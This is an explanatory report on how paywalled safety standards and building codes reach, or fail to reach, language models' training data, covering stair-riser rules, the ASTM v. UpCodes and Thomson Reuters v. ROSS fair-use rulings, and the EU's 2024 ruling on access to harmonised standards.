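# Paywalled Standards and What Language Models Know About Safety Rules

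## How safety rules are published and how language models learn them

Technical standards, building codes and clinical guidelines are written rules about how to build a house or treat a patient safely. Private and semi-public organisations write most of them. Many of these organisations sell the text, show it only on a restricted web page, or forbid anyone to use it with AI software. Most commentary on the rules, such as manufacturers' guides, course notes, inspectors' blogs and forum answers, is free. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the open web. A model may therefore have learned a safety rule only from commentary, and may repeat the commentary's errors. Whether this happens depends on who can read these documents and how models learn facts.

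### Who writes the rules and who pays

A standard is a document that sets technical requirements, such as how thick a pipe wall must be or how to test a helmet. In *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards*, a guide for law teachers, Coglianese (2022) explains that nongovernmental organisations write voluntary standards, and that these influence industry even though they are voluntary.

The best-known standards body is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in Geneva, whose members are national standards bodies. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes standards for electrical goods. In the United States, ASTM International writes standards for materials and products, the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) writes fire and electrical codes, and the International Code Council (ICC) writes the International Building Code and the International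 Residential Code. The last two are model codes, which a state or city can adopt as law instead of drafting its own. Clinical guidelines come from medical societies and public health institutes. A panel of doctors reviews the trials and recommends a treatment, and hospitals and insurers then judge care against the recommendation.

Standards bodies pay for much of this work by selling the documents. *Shaping the future through standards*, ISO's annual review for 2024, reports 22.6 million Swiss francs from membership fees and 22 million, about 44 percent of total revenue, from ISO's own sales and royalties from members who sell its standards. The IEC (2026) took in 17.2 million francs from sales and royalties in 2025, just under half of its operating income, and first among its listed risks is the disruption that would follow if standards became free. ASTM's share is higher, about 70 percent,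 according to Restrepo (2026) in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, a federal appeals court opinion.

Standards bodies argue that selling standards keeps them independent. In a statement that appears in Fire Safe San Mateo's *NFPA makes important safety codes and standards available for free online*, the NFPA said that "nobody can influence us by threatening to withhold funds" because its money comes from thousands of users who buy copies rather than from a few big interests. The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates standards work in the United States, adds in *Why aren't standards free?* that sales also cover the cost of explaining standards to regulators and defending them in court. The independence argument is weaker than it sounds, at least for the international bodies. ISO says its Geneva secretariat accounts for only about one fifth of the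 cost of its standards work. The organisations that manage the projects or lend their experts cover the rest, so outside interests already pay for most of it. But the secretariat still needs funding, and the obvious alternative, higher membership fees, would make it harder for small participants to join in.

### How a voluntary document becomes binding

Both contracts and laws can require compliance with a standard. Laws usually do this through incorporation by reference, which means naming the document without printing its text. American federal agencies have done this for decades, under a 1966 provision that allows it for material "reasonably available" to the people affected. Bremer (2022), in another teaching guide, calls public access the central question of the practice, since standards bodies claim copyright in the documents and depend on income from selling them. Strauss (2013), in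 *Private Standards Organizations and Public Law*, gives the example of caution signs. To find out which colours the federal workplace-safety regulator required on them, people had to buy a standard from ANSI at whatever price ANSI chose.

Incorporation can also be indirect. Philadelphia's building code adopts the 2018 International Building Code, which cites standards from ASTM and others. A builder who wants to know the law has to read through three documents, the last of which is not named in the city's own text.

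Then there is the question of which edition. The Oklahoma Uniform Building Code Commission's *Adopted Codes* set the state's minimum rules for small houses. Until 14 September 2026 these were the 2018 edition of the International Residential Code with state amendments. On that day the 2024 edition took over, and the commission expressly declined to adopt the 2021 edition for any purpose. The commission also moved the section on automatic fire systems in one- and two-family dwellings out of the body of the code and into an appendix, which it then left out of the statewide minimum. Someone with a perfect copy of the 2024 model code could therefore still get Oklahoma law wrong. (Even the printing is unclear: a notice at the head of the rules refers to the first printing, the rule itself to the second.)

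The maximum height allowed for a stair riser, the vertical part of a step, depends on the place, the year and the type of stair. Section R311.7.5.1 of the residential code sets the limit at 7¾ inches in the version that the City of Boise (2022) prints, with a separate provision for spiral stairways. The South Carolina Code of Regulations' *IRC R311.7.5.1 Risers* keeps the 7¾-inch limit but allows 8 inches for masonry stairs. In Grand Island, Nebraska, a city ordinance, *IRC - Amendment of Section R311.7.5.1*, sets the limit at 8 inches for everyone.

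### Access barriers, from hardest to softest

An access barrier is anything that keeps a reader from the official wording of a rule, called the primary text. It may also block crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk.

Price is the hardest barrier to reading a safety standard. ISO 13849-1:2023 covers the parts of a machine's control system that perform safety functions, such as stopping a press when someone opens the guard. The Swedish standards institute, SIS, sells it for 2,819 kronor on its page *Safety of machinery*. Anyone can read the title, scope and a preview there for free, but not the full requirements. A model that learned only from such pages could describe what the standard is about but would have no source for the details.

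Buying a standard does not include permission to use its text with AI, either. ISO's *Terms and conditions of sale* gives the buyer a licence for one edition, and a single-user licence forbids sharing the file, even with a colleague. The buyer needs a separate licence to train a model on the text, prompt a model with it, or have a model summarise or translate it. An engineer who buys a standard and pastes a clause into a chatbot for an explanation without one breaches the terms. The terms also require an extra licence to reproduce any part of a standard in manuals or training materials, which gives people who write about standards a good reason to paraphrase.

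Some safety rules are published on view-only web pages. Anyone can read the ICC's International Residential Code online for free, but *Accessing the International Codes*, from the borough of Phoenixville, Pennsylvania, warns residents that the free service displays one section or subsection at a time and allows little searching or printing.

Requiring a free login restricts access even less. The NFPA has offered its codes, including NFPA 70, the National Electrical Code, this way since at least January 2017, when an archived copy of its *Free access* described the sign-in and the read-only view. Readers cannot download or print the documents, according to the International Association of Fire Chiefs' *NFPA Codes and Standards (Free Access)*. The University at Buffalo Libraries' guide for students, *National Fire Protection Association Codes and Standards*, lists the current versions as free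 and the older ones as for sale, so where a state still enforces an older edition, the free text may not be the one that applies.

Some publishers let people read their text but prohibit AI use by contract. This is true of certain cancer guidelines and of the International Building Code, which also has a restricted free view. The International Code Council (ICC) declares its codes "not available for Large Language Model training, consumption, or reproduction" in *About This Site*, and its *ICC Website Terms of Use* (2023) had already excluded data mining and robots from the licence. Unlike a price or a login, a contract doesn't mechanically stop a crawler, so it works only if the crawler's operator honours it.

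Finally, some texts are fully open. South Carolina's stair rule is one: the whole section stands on a public legal website.

Text that a publisher restricts can also appear on open sites. Boise's handout, for example, reproduces the ICC's stair section word for word on a public web page. A paywall on the publisher's site is therefore reason to suspect, but not proof, that the primary text is missing from a model's training data.

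### How a language model comes by a fact

Training data is the text a model learns from before its release. For each position in a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. If it gave the piece that actually came next probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of pieces. Later rounds of training shape how the model answers questions, but most of its facts come from this stage.

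Suppose the training data contained the sentence "The maximum riser height is …" ten times, eight times with 7¾ inches and twice with 8¼. The total penalty is lowest when the model gives the first number a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The penalty doesn't depend on which sentence is official, so by default the model favors the number people wrote most often. Developers can give more weight to sources they trust, and a model can learn that the number differs by city or year if the surrounding words make this clear.

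An answer from memory, or closed-book answer, is one that a model produces from its parameters alone. LLMpedia, an encyclopedia that language models write without looking anything up, contains many such answers. In LLMpedia's *NFPA 70*, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gives 2023 as the latest version of the National Electrical Code. ANSI now sells a newer one, *NFPA 70 National Electrical Code, 2026 edition*. The model's answer may well have been right when its training data ended, but it will stay at 2023 as new editions come out.

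In retrieval, a search program looks through the web or a private library when a question arrives, picks the passages that seem most relevant and adds them to the question before the model answers. This can make up for outdated training data, provided that the search program can reach the right document and picks the right passage from it, and that the model applies the passage correctly.

### Five links and their rivals

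Put together, these facts suggest a hypothesis about why a model might get a safety rule wrong. It has five links:

1. The primary text is missing from the training data, because an access barrier kept it out.
2. Secondary commentary, meaning anything written about the primary text, takes its place.
3. The commentary departs from the text. It drops an exception, mixes editions, or turns "should" into "shall".
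4. The model repeats the departure when it answers from memory.
5. Retrieval does not help, because the search program meets the same barrier and comes back with the same commentary.

The difference between "should" and "shall" in the third link matters because in a standard "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The two often appear together. According to its scope statement, ISO 13849-1 contains requirements, recommendations and guidance. Careful publishers also warn readers not to confuse a rule with commentary on it. The International Code Council's *2024 IBC Code and Commentary* prints the ICC's explanations beneath the code text and calls them advisory only and no substitute for the code.

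Free commentary on a code rarely includes the code's text. Jaspector's *What are the stair dimension requirements under IRC 2024?*, a page from a website that sells answers to building-code questions, gives the maximum riser as 8¼ inches and the minimum tread as 9 inches. For the 2021 edition, Jaspector's *What stairway details does the IRC require beyond basic guard height?* gives 7¾ and 10 inches. The model code may have changed between editions, or the 2024 page may be giving the figures that the National Association of Home Builders' *Stair Geometry Standards* urges states and cities to write into their local amendments, which are also 8¼ and 9 inches. The two pages don't show which explanation is right, so a reader would have to check the 2024 code itself.

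A model can give a wrong answer for different reasons. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a builder in Boise that an ordinary stair riser may be 8 inches high. The official section may have appeared in the training data too rarely for the model to learn the number. Or the model may have reproduced the section correctly but misapplied it, for instance by treating the stair as a spiral one. Or it may have given the rule for another town, such as Grand Island, where 8 inches is allowed.

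Bad reasoning is the easiest of these to test for. A researcher can add the official section to the question and ask the model again. If the error persists, missing text cannot explain it. If the error disappears, the test shows only that the model needed the text. This is weaker evidence for the paywall hypothesis than it looks, because the model would improve whether the section was absent from its training data or the model had recalled it badly.

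The most direct way to find out whether a standard was missing from a model's training data or is just badly recalled is to search that data, but few developers publish it. Without the data, a researcher can ask the model to continue a passage of the standard word for word, or to pick the genuine wording out from altered copies. Success is good evidence that the text, or a long quotation from it, was in the training data, but failure is harder to interpret because models cannot reproduce most of what they trained on. Researchers can therefore run the same test on a free rule that is about as technical and as widely discussed. If models do just as badly on that rule, the paywall is probably not the cause.

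A model may be confusing places or editions if its wrong answer is correct somewhere else and naming the city and year in the question corrects it. But commentary that mixes editions would lead to the same wrong answer, so someone has to check the commentary. If free pages wrongly give 8 inches for Boise, that supports the hypothesis that the model learned the error from them. If every page is right about its own town, the mix-up happened inside the model.

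Unlike its rivals, the hypothesis predicts that errors common in free commentary but absent from the official text will appear in models' answers more often than other errors that are just as easy to make. Errors scattered at random would count against it.

A language model that trained on the official section of a standard and on fifty faulty summaries of it may still repeat the summaries' errors, because the summaries outnumber the official text. Removing the paywall would then do little for answers from memory, though it could still help retrieval. It is easier to check whether a paywall caused a wrong answer when the model used retrieval, since many search tools list the pages they fetched. If the list includes the official text and the answer is still wrong, the paywall did not cause the error.

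## Building standards in American law: ASTM v. UpCodes

A search tool can fetch the official text of a standard only if someone has made it accessible. Publishers often choose not to, and the main legal fight in the United States over whether anyone else may do so concerns building standards. On 7 April 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, let a website called UpCodes keep showing ten ASTM standards for free while ASTM sues it for copyright infringement. The case was not about language models, but the ruling affects whether the text of such standards is on the web. One of the ten standards also gives a numerical example of what a summary can lose.

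### How the ten standards came to be online

UpCodes is a for-profit startup founded in 2016 that runs a searchable library of building codes. Anyone who opens an account can read and copy the codes, and the standards they cite, for free. Subscribers pay for extras such as bookmarks, annotation and an AI assistant. The company's policy is to publish only the law. A user looking up a standard must first choose a city or state, then sees the edition that applies there, with any local amendments, even if the publisher has since replaced that edition.

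In April 2024 UpCodes added ten ASTM standards on steel and aluminium for construction to its website without a licence. They are binding in Philadelphia through the 2018 International Building Code, under which cited standards "are part of this code to the extent of the reference". ASTM has since revised nine of the ten. The UpCodes text of those nine is out of date as engineering advice but still correct as law.

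ASTM sued in the federal trial court in Philadelphia and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have made UpCodes take the standards down before any trial. The trial judge refused in October 2024, and ASTM appealed. Most of ASTM's revenue comes from selling standards, including through a subscription to more than 2,300 that building codes cite.

### The four factors

UpCodes did not deny copying but argued fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. The defendant has to prove fair use, and courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

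To assess the purpose of a copy, courts ask whether it is "transformative", meaning that it has a different aim or character from the original. UpCodes had changed nothing in the standards, but Judge Restrepo, writing for a panel of three, held that a copy can be transformative in purpose without any change to the words. ASTM publishes standards to tell industry what the best current practice is, while UpCodes publishes them to tell people what the law is. The outdated editions were the best evidence of this difference, because a guide to good practice would have little reason to include nine superseded standards.

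ASTM's best precedent was the case of the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that lent out digital copies of printed books. Another appeals court ruled against the Archive in 2024. Restrepo distinguished that case on the ground that the Archive's copies served the same purpose as the publishers' own, giving people books to read. The distinction isn't entirely clean, because architects and engineers use both ASTM and UpCodes to comply with building codes. Restrepo conceded this but answered that some overlap in audience doesn't defeat fair use. ASTM may still be able to strengthen its case later, because the evidence didn't show whether its building-code subscription includes the older editions or arranges them by code, as UpCodes does. If it does, the two purposes are much closer.

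UpCodes' business model counted for little either way. The free standards probably attract people who later pay, but they pay for the software. The second factor clearly favored UpCodes, since copyright protects factual works less strongly than creative ones, and a standard for steel is highly factual. The third factor would normally count against someone who copies a whole document, but Restrepo held that if the law adopts an entire standard, a site that publishes the law may copy the entire standard. Under a footnote limiting this holding, a standard that the building code merely mentions doesn't become free to copy in full, because the wording of the reference determines how much of the standard is law.

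The fourth factor gave the court the most trouble. UpCodes gives away complete documents that ASTM sells, and the factor covers lost sales of that sort, but the court had no measure of the loss. ASTM showed that a modest number of people who had opened the ten standards on UpCodes were ASTM subscribers, or shared an email domain with one, but it did not show how many of them had cancelled. It also had no figure for the share of its revenue that comes from standards cited in law. UpCodes had evidence that sales of the individual documents fell significantly once ASTM updated them. If most buyers want the current edition, free copies of old ones may cost ASTM little, even if the copies are perfect substitutes.

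The argument that the free copies are out of date depends on lawmakers being slow to adopt new editions. The tenth standard was still current, so anyone who reads it on UpCodes has the same document that ASTM sells today. If a state kept up with new editions, many more of the free copies would be current, and the argument would weaken with each one.

Restrepo then weighed the public benefit of free access against the public harm if ASTM could no longer afford to write good standards. The court couldn't tell how likely that harm was, because it didn't know how much money ASTM would lose. It called the fourth factor equivocal and sided with UpCodes because the other three factors favoured it.

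### A likely winner, before trial

The appeals court decided only that the trial judge was entitled to refuse the injunction, because UpCodes would probably win on fair use. A trial could still bring out the missing sales figures and lead to a different result.

Some accounts of the ruling omit that it was preliminary. The legal news service Law360's page on the case, *American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes, Inc. et al*, carries the headline "3rd Circ. Rules No Infringement In Posting Of Building Codes". Bloomberg Law's *Third Circuit Lets Site Keep Building Codes Online During Suit* (2026) correctly indicates that the suit was continuing, and the U.S. Copyright Office's two-page summary, *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), classes the outcome as a preliminary finding. Commentary on safety rules can go wrong in the same way, by dropping the word that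 limits the statement, though the Law360 headline is only one example and concerns a court ruling rather than a standard.

### The pile and the appendix

One of the ten standards, ASTM A252, covers steel pipe piles, the hollow columns that builders drive into the ground to carry a building's weight. Under the International Building Code, such piles "shall conform to the material requirements in ASTM A252", but the code gives no details. Steel mills can't roll every pipe to exactly the thickness ordered, so the standard allows the wall to be up to 12.5 percent thinner than the nominal thickness specified in the order.

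For a pile with a nominal wall of 0.375 inch, the calculation is:

minimum thickness = 0.375 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.328 inch

Under A252, a wall that measures 0.330 inch passes, and one that measures 0.320 inch fails. ASTM lists the minimums for a range of nominal thicknesses in a table in an appendix it labels "non-mandatory". ASTM argued that UpCodes had no good reason to copy non-binding parts of a standard. Restrepo rejected that argument, using the A252 table as his example, because people use the table to look up the minimum thickness that the binding part requires.

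A reader with a calculator doesn't need the table, but it prevents an easy mistake. Suppose an inspector measures a wall at 0.330 inch, remembers "12.5 percent", and adds 12.5 percent to the measurement. The result is 0.371 inch, just short of the nominal 0.375, so the inspector rejects a sound pile. The inspector should have taken the percentage of the nominal thickness instead of the measured one. Anyone with the table would see that 0.330 is above the minimum.

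A summary of A252 that gives only the nominal thickness may also lead a reader to treat 0.375 inch as the minimum. Writing that walls "may vary by 12.5 percent" adds an upper limit that the rule on thin walls doesn't contain.

The edition matters as much as the appendix. If a later edition tightened the allowance to 10 percent, the minimum for the same pile would rise to 0.3375 inch, and the 0.330-inch wall would fail the new standard while still meeting Philadelphia's code. If it loosened the allowance to 15 percent instead, the minimum would fall to 0.319 inch, and someone relying on the new edition could approve a 0.320-inch wall that the city's law forbids. A summary that leaves out the edition gives the reader no way to notice either problem.

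These faulty summaries are all invented. Nobody in the lawsuit had to show that real commentary on A252 contains such errors, or that a language model repeats them. The example shows only that commentary could easily distort the rule.

### The cases before it

American courts have argued for decades about who owns a privately written text once it becomes law. Peter Veeck posted the building codes of two small Texas towns, both of which had adopted a model code wholesale. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and its neighbours, held that once a town enacts a model code, anyone may copy it as that town's law. The court set aside the harder question of standards that a law only cites, such as A252.

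The same court went further in 2024. According to Law360's *Code Publisher Seeks Rehearing After 5th Circuit Finds Codes Uncopyrightable* (2024), a divided panel ruled for a publisher that had reproduced Canadian codes in full, and the Canadian standards body asked for a rehearing, arguing that the judges were wrong to treat its codes as Canadian law.

In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Georgia had no copyright in the annotations to its official code. Under copyright law, legislators can't be authors of what they write in their official role, and the annotations were the legislature's work. The rule doesn't directly cover ASTM, whose committees are private. Restrepo cited the case for the narrower point that officially non-binding text can matter a great deal in practice.

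The closest precedent is *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org*. Public.Resource.Org is a nonprofit that posts legal materials online, including hundreds of standards. ASTM and two other standards bodies sued it and at first won an order against it. In 2018 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. threw out that order and asked the trial court to examine fair use more fully. In 2023 the appeals court ruled that the nonprofit could post 184 standards that laws had directly incorporated by reference. *UpCodes* extends the reasoning to a for-profit company and to standards that enter the law through a model code.

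Public.Resource.Org posted hundreds of standards online years before today's chatbots existed, so a crawler could have collected them there even though the publishers charged for them.

The National Fire Protection Association also sued UpCodes, in California, over the association's own codes. In *NFPA v. UpCodes* (2024), UpCodes asked the trial court for summary judgment on fair use, meaning a ruling in its favour without a trial. The court found that UpCodes uses free content to attract people and turns some of them into paying customers. ASTM quoted this finding in Philadelphia, but Restrepo gave it little weight. A court considering such a request must read the evidence in the other side's favour, so the finding describes what a jury could believe and doesn't establish what happened.

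### What "available" means

Under the 1966 rule, a standard that a federal agency incorporates must be "reasonably available". The agency also needs approval from the Director of the Federal Register, the government's free daily journal of new rules. When the Office of the Federal Register revised its regulations in 2014, it declined to require free online access, so the full text of a standard may still be for sale. Agencies must instead explain how people can get the standard and summarise it in the notice that announces the rule. These requirements don't bind Philadelphia, which can adopt a model code on its own terms.

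Standards bodies have responded to complaints about access by opening online reading rooms, such as the NFPA's, where people can view certain standards without paying. These are useful for checking one clause, but less so for searching a long document or quoting it in a complaint. The Washington court counted such limits against the standards bodies in its 2023 ruling. ASTM also says it will give a free copy to anyone who can't afford one, but Restrepo found the request procedure unclear and saw no evidence that anyone had used it for the ten standards.

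A crawler can collect little from most reading rooms because it has no account, and UpCodes requires an account too. The Philadelphia ruling removes the price for human readers, but a company that collects web pages in bulk may still be unable to get the standards.

### The Pro Codes Act

Congress is considering the Pro Codes Act, which would let a standard keep its copyright after a law incorporates it, as long as the standards body lets the public read it online for free. According to a summary of the House version by BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, the standards body could require readers to open an account, provided that it charges nothing and doesn't misuse their personal information. Anyone who accuses a standards body of breaking these conditions would have to prove it.

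It is less clear how far the bill would help ASTM against UpCodes. The Philadelphia judges assumed that ASTM still had its copyright and found that UpCodes probably had a defence. The bill might still weaken that defence in practice, since a court may see less need for a free copy on UpCodes if ASTM offers one itself. The bill would change very little for AI. A view-only page behind a login would satisfy it, so people could read the official text but crawlers still couldn't.

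Neither version of the Pro Codes Act had become law as of the latest records. The House bill, H.R. 4072, dates from 23 June 2025 and was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Pro Codes Act*. The Senate bill, S. 4145, followed on 19 March 2026, and PolicySoup's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* still listed it as in committee at the start of September. Each bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

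A House subcommittee held a hearing on the subject on 21 April 2026, two weeks after the *UpCodes* ruling. Three of the four witnesses listed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting U.S. Leadership in Codes Development and Enhancing Public Access* (2026) were from the publishers' side: the president of the NFPA, the general counsel of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, and the chief executive of the Copyright Alliance, a lobby group for copyright owners. The fourth was Jonathan Band, a copyright lawyer.

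### Who pays if the text is free

The standards bodies' case is first about money and then about safety. They argue that if anyone may post a standard for free once a law cites it, sales will fall and the bodies will write fewer or worse standards. The American National Standards Institute made this argument to the Philadelphia court. The American Medical Association and the American Dental Association also filed a brief on ASTM's side. By the same argument, governments would suffer too, because they would have to write technical rules that they now get from these bodies.

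On the other side, people have to obey the law whether or not they can afford to read it. The law firm Reed Smith, in *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In*, remarks that it seems odd to have to pay ASTM to read a law. Besides builders, tenants may want to know whether their building is safe, and journalists may want to check whether an inspector did the job. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help, backed UpCodes for this reason. Its *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* notes that it had joined 11 media organisations in a similar brief for Public.Resource.Org in 2022. Research libraries also welcomed the ruling, which ARL Policy Notes' *Court Rules in Favor of Public Access to Information* (2026) called a win for the public.

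The evidence so far favours access, mainly because the publishers have not measured their losses, though they have had the chance. In 2023, after roughly a decade of litigation, the Washington court also doubted their claims of serious market harm. That doesn't prove the harm is small. UpCodes had posted ten standards out of thousands, and even if one website barely affects sales, twenty might reduce them substantially. ASTM could strengthen its case considerably by showing what share of its income comes from standards cited in law, and how many customers cancelled after a free copy appeared.

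### Why the ruling doesn't cover AI training

AI companies have an interest in a ruling that lets a business copy whole technical documents without paying. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, suggested that the ruling might give them a way to win their own cases, but warned that it might be hard to apply to AI.

The ruling is hard to apply to model training because nearly every step of its reasoning depends on how UpCodes uses the text. UpCodes shows the public the exact words of the law in each place and leaves out standards that no law has adopted. A company that trains a model copies the text to teach the model, which may never show anyone the original wording. The company would probably also want ISO's machine-safety standards, whether or not any law cites them. The justification for copying entire documents is weaker too, because it rested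 on the need to publish the law in full. The court also considered only the posting of the ten standards, not whether UpCodes may feed them to its own AI tools.

A retrieval tool might be in a better legal position. If it finds the clause that applies in Philadelphia and displays it word for word, it does much the same thing as UpCodes. No court has ruled on such a tool in these cases, though, and the precedent would apply less directly to a tool that paraphrased the clause.

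### The same court and ROSS Intelligence

The Third Circuit soon had to decide a case that did involve AI training. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, built a search engine for court opinions that competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, which appear above the opinion. The court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how ROSS used the headnotes.

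ROSS wanted its program to find passages that answered questions asked in ordinary English. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions. The writers graded every passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant to teach the program to recognize useful answers. They drew on Westlaw headnotes for thousands of the questions. The trial court compared the texts and found 2,243 headnotes where the copying was beyond reasonable dispute.

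A court opinion is like the primary text of a standard, and a headnote is like secondary commentary. Court opinions are free of copyright, and ROSS had about ten million of them, but Thomson Reuters owned the headnotes. This is the reverse of the usual situation with ASTM's standards, where ASTM owns the official text and most of the commentary is free.

On 27 April 2026, the Third Circuit ordered both sides in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) to explain in seven pages what effect, if any, *UpCodes* had on the appeal. Both said the ruling helped them, according to LawNext's *Each Side Claims the Same Recent Ruling Supports Its Position* (2026). At the June hearing, before a panel that included Restrepo, the lawyer for ROSS opened by asking for a reversal based on *UpCodes*, according to the Third Circuit's transcript (2026). The law firm Sterne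 Kessler saw a risk in this approach, pointing out in *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* that UpCodes did well because ASTM couldn't prove that the free copies were taking over its market, whereas Thomson Reuters seemed to have firmer evidence of harm.

ROSS lost on 29 September. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's, to compete with it. The facts were much worse for ROSS than for UpCodes. ROSS had advertised itself against Westlaw, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. ROSS also had less need to copy. UpCodes can't publish the law without copying its words, but ROSS's contractor could have written its own questions without the headnotes, which only made them easier to frame.

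The ruling against ROSS was the first by an American appeals court on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). ROSS had already shut down its service in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. The ruling's effect on chatbots is uncertain. Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS's program was not generative AI, because it only returned passages from existing opinions. A chatbot that explains A252 in its own words writes new text. AI companies argue that this makes their use of the training text transformative, and copyright owners reply that the new text competes with theirs.

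Commentators have drawn opposite lessons from *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. Madigan (2026) gives the Copyright Alliance's view in its title, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court damaged fair use and misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect a phrase if there are very few ways to express its idea. The doctrine could matter for standards, since there are few ways to write that a pipe's wall may be 12.5 percent thinner than nominal. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other AI defendants' cases to test the ruling almost immediately.

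The April ruling did not resolve the *UpCodes* suit, and Law360's page on the case listed nothing later as of June 2026. Even a final win for UpCodes would leave the publishers' contracts in place. Fair use is a defence to a copyright claim, but a company that bought a standard under terms that forbid AI use could still be sued for breach of contract. In 2024, the European Union's highest court ruled for free access on a different basis, the public's right to see the law.

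## European harmonised standards and the 2024 disclosure ruling

The European case began in 2018, when Public.Resource.Org and an Irish transparency group, Right to Know, asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, for copies of four safety standards. Because they were asking for access, the dispute was about whether the public has a right to see a standard that the Commission holds, not about fair use. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the public does have that right. People can now read such standards for free, but they have to request them, so the ruling does little to help crawlers collect the text.

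### What a harmonised standard is

EU product laws usually set the safety goal and leave the technical detail to standards. The Commission asks one of three European bodies to write them: CEN for most products, CENELEC for electrical goods, or ETSI for telecommunications. If the Commission accepts the result, it cites the standard's number and title in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A product that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Manufacturers may ignore the standard, but they must then prove another way that the product is legal.

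The Official Journal doesn't print the standard itself. National standards bodies, such as SIS in Sweden, sell it.

One of the four standards, EN 12472, is used to check compliance with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which limits how much nickel may escape from watches, earrings and other things worn against the skin. The limit for most of them is 0.5 micrograms per square centimetre per week, and a coated item has to stay below it for at least two years of normal use. These requirements are free to read online. Because a laboratory can't wait two years to test a watch strap, EN 12472 sets out how to simulate the wear. A language model trained only on the free text would learn the limit but not the test method.

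### The request and the refusal

The other three standards were parts of EN 71, the European series on toy safety. They covered chemistry sets, other chemical toys, and nitrosamines, a group of chemicals that can cause cancer and are found in some rubber. The applicants requested access under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's freedom of information law. According to Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money*, the Commission refused because CEN held copyright in the standards and the law protects commercial interests, including intellectual property. That protection does not apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

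The applicants challenged the refusal in the General Court, the EU's lower court, and cited an earlier case, *James Elliott*. In that case, an Irish builder had sued a supplier over stone fill that swelled and damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a document that a private body had written. The Court ruled in 2016 that it could, because a harmonised standard is part of EU law. The applicants argued that if the standards were law, they couldn't be under copyright and had to be available for everyone to read.

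The General Court ruled against the applicants in July 2021. It accepted that the standards were original enough for copyright and that giving them away would hurt CEN's sales. It also thought the public interest in keeping the standards system working outweighed the interest in free access.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the Commission's refusal. It started from *James Elliott* and considered how harmonised standards work in practice. The Commission requests them, supervises their drafting and decides whether to cite them. Following them is formally voluntary, but a manufacturer that takes another route may need costly expert evidence. For the nickel standard, however, REACH made the test method compulsory.

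The Court reasoned from this that people may need to read a standard to find out whether a product, or their own conduct, complies with the law. It therefore held that the rule of law and the EU's commitment to openness created an overriding public interest in disclosure. This argument is strongest for the nickel standard. For the toy standards, it depends on how hard it is to do without the presumption of conformity, but the Court did not treat them differently.

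The Court did not decide whether harmonised standards are under copyright, because the public interest was enough to settle the case. Its Advocate General, who gives the judges a non-binding opinion, had proposed that such standards should have no copyright. CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024), issued the same day, welcomed the Court's decision not to follow that proposal. The title is true in a narrow sense, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the Court had upheld the copyright. After another ruling on access, CEN and CENELEC (2026) wrote more exactly that the Court "does not pronounce itself on the existence or not of copyright".

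The ruling also left it unclear how the Commission should provide access. Verfassungsblog (2024), a constitutional law website, asked whether the Commission now had to publish the full standards in the Official Journal or only release them on request. Crawlers can collect published pages but can't file requests, so this question matters more for them than the copyright question.

### Reading on request

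So far, access to harmonised standards has mostly been by request. Under Regulation 1049/2001, any EU citizen or resident, or any company with a registered office in the EU, can request a document without giving a reason. National standards bodies have also set up platforms for reading harmonised standards, according to *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'*, a notice from IBF Solutions, which sells product-safety software.

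The regulation lets applicants choose to receive a copy to keep, in electronic form if one exists. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) prefer narrower access. Their response to the EU's plans for the single market supported free "readability" while insisting on copyright, which suggests text that people can view on a screen but not download. Even someone who obtains a file can't necessarily share it. The two bodies pointed out in a statement reported by Euronews (2024) that releasing a document doesn't cancel copyright rules that limit how others may reproduce or use it.

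The right is also limited to documents that the Commission has. This should rarely be an obstacle for CEN's standards, since CEN (2026) reports that the Commission has permanent access to them, including drafts.

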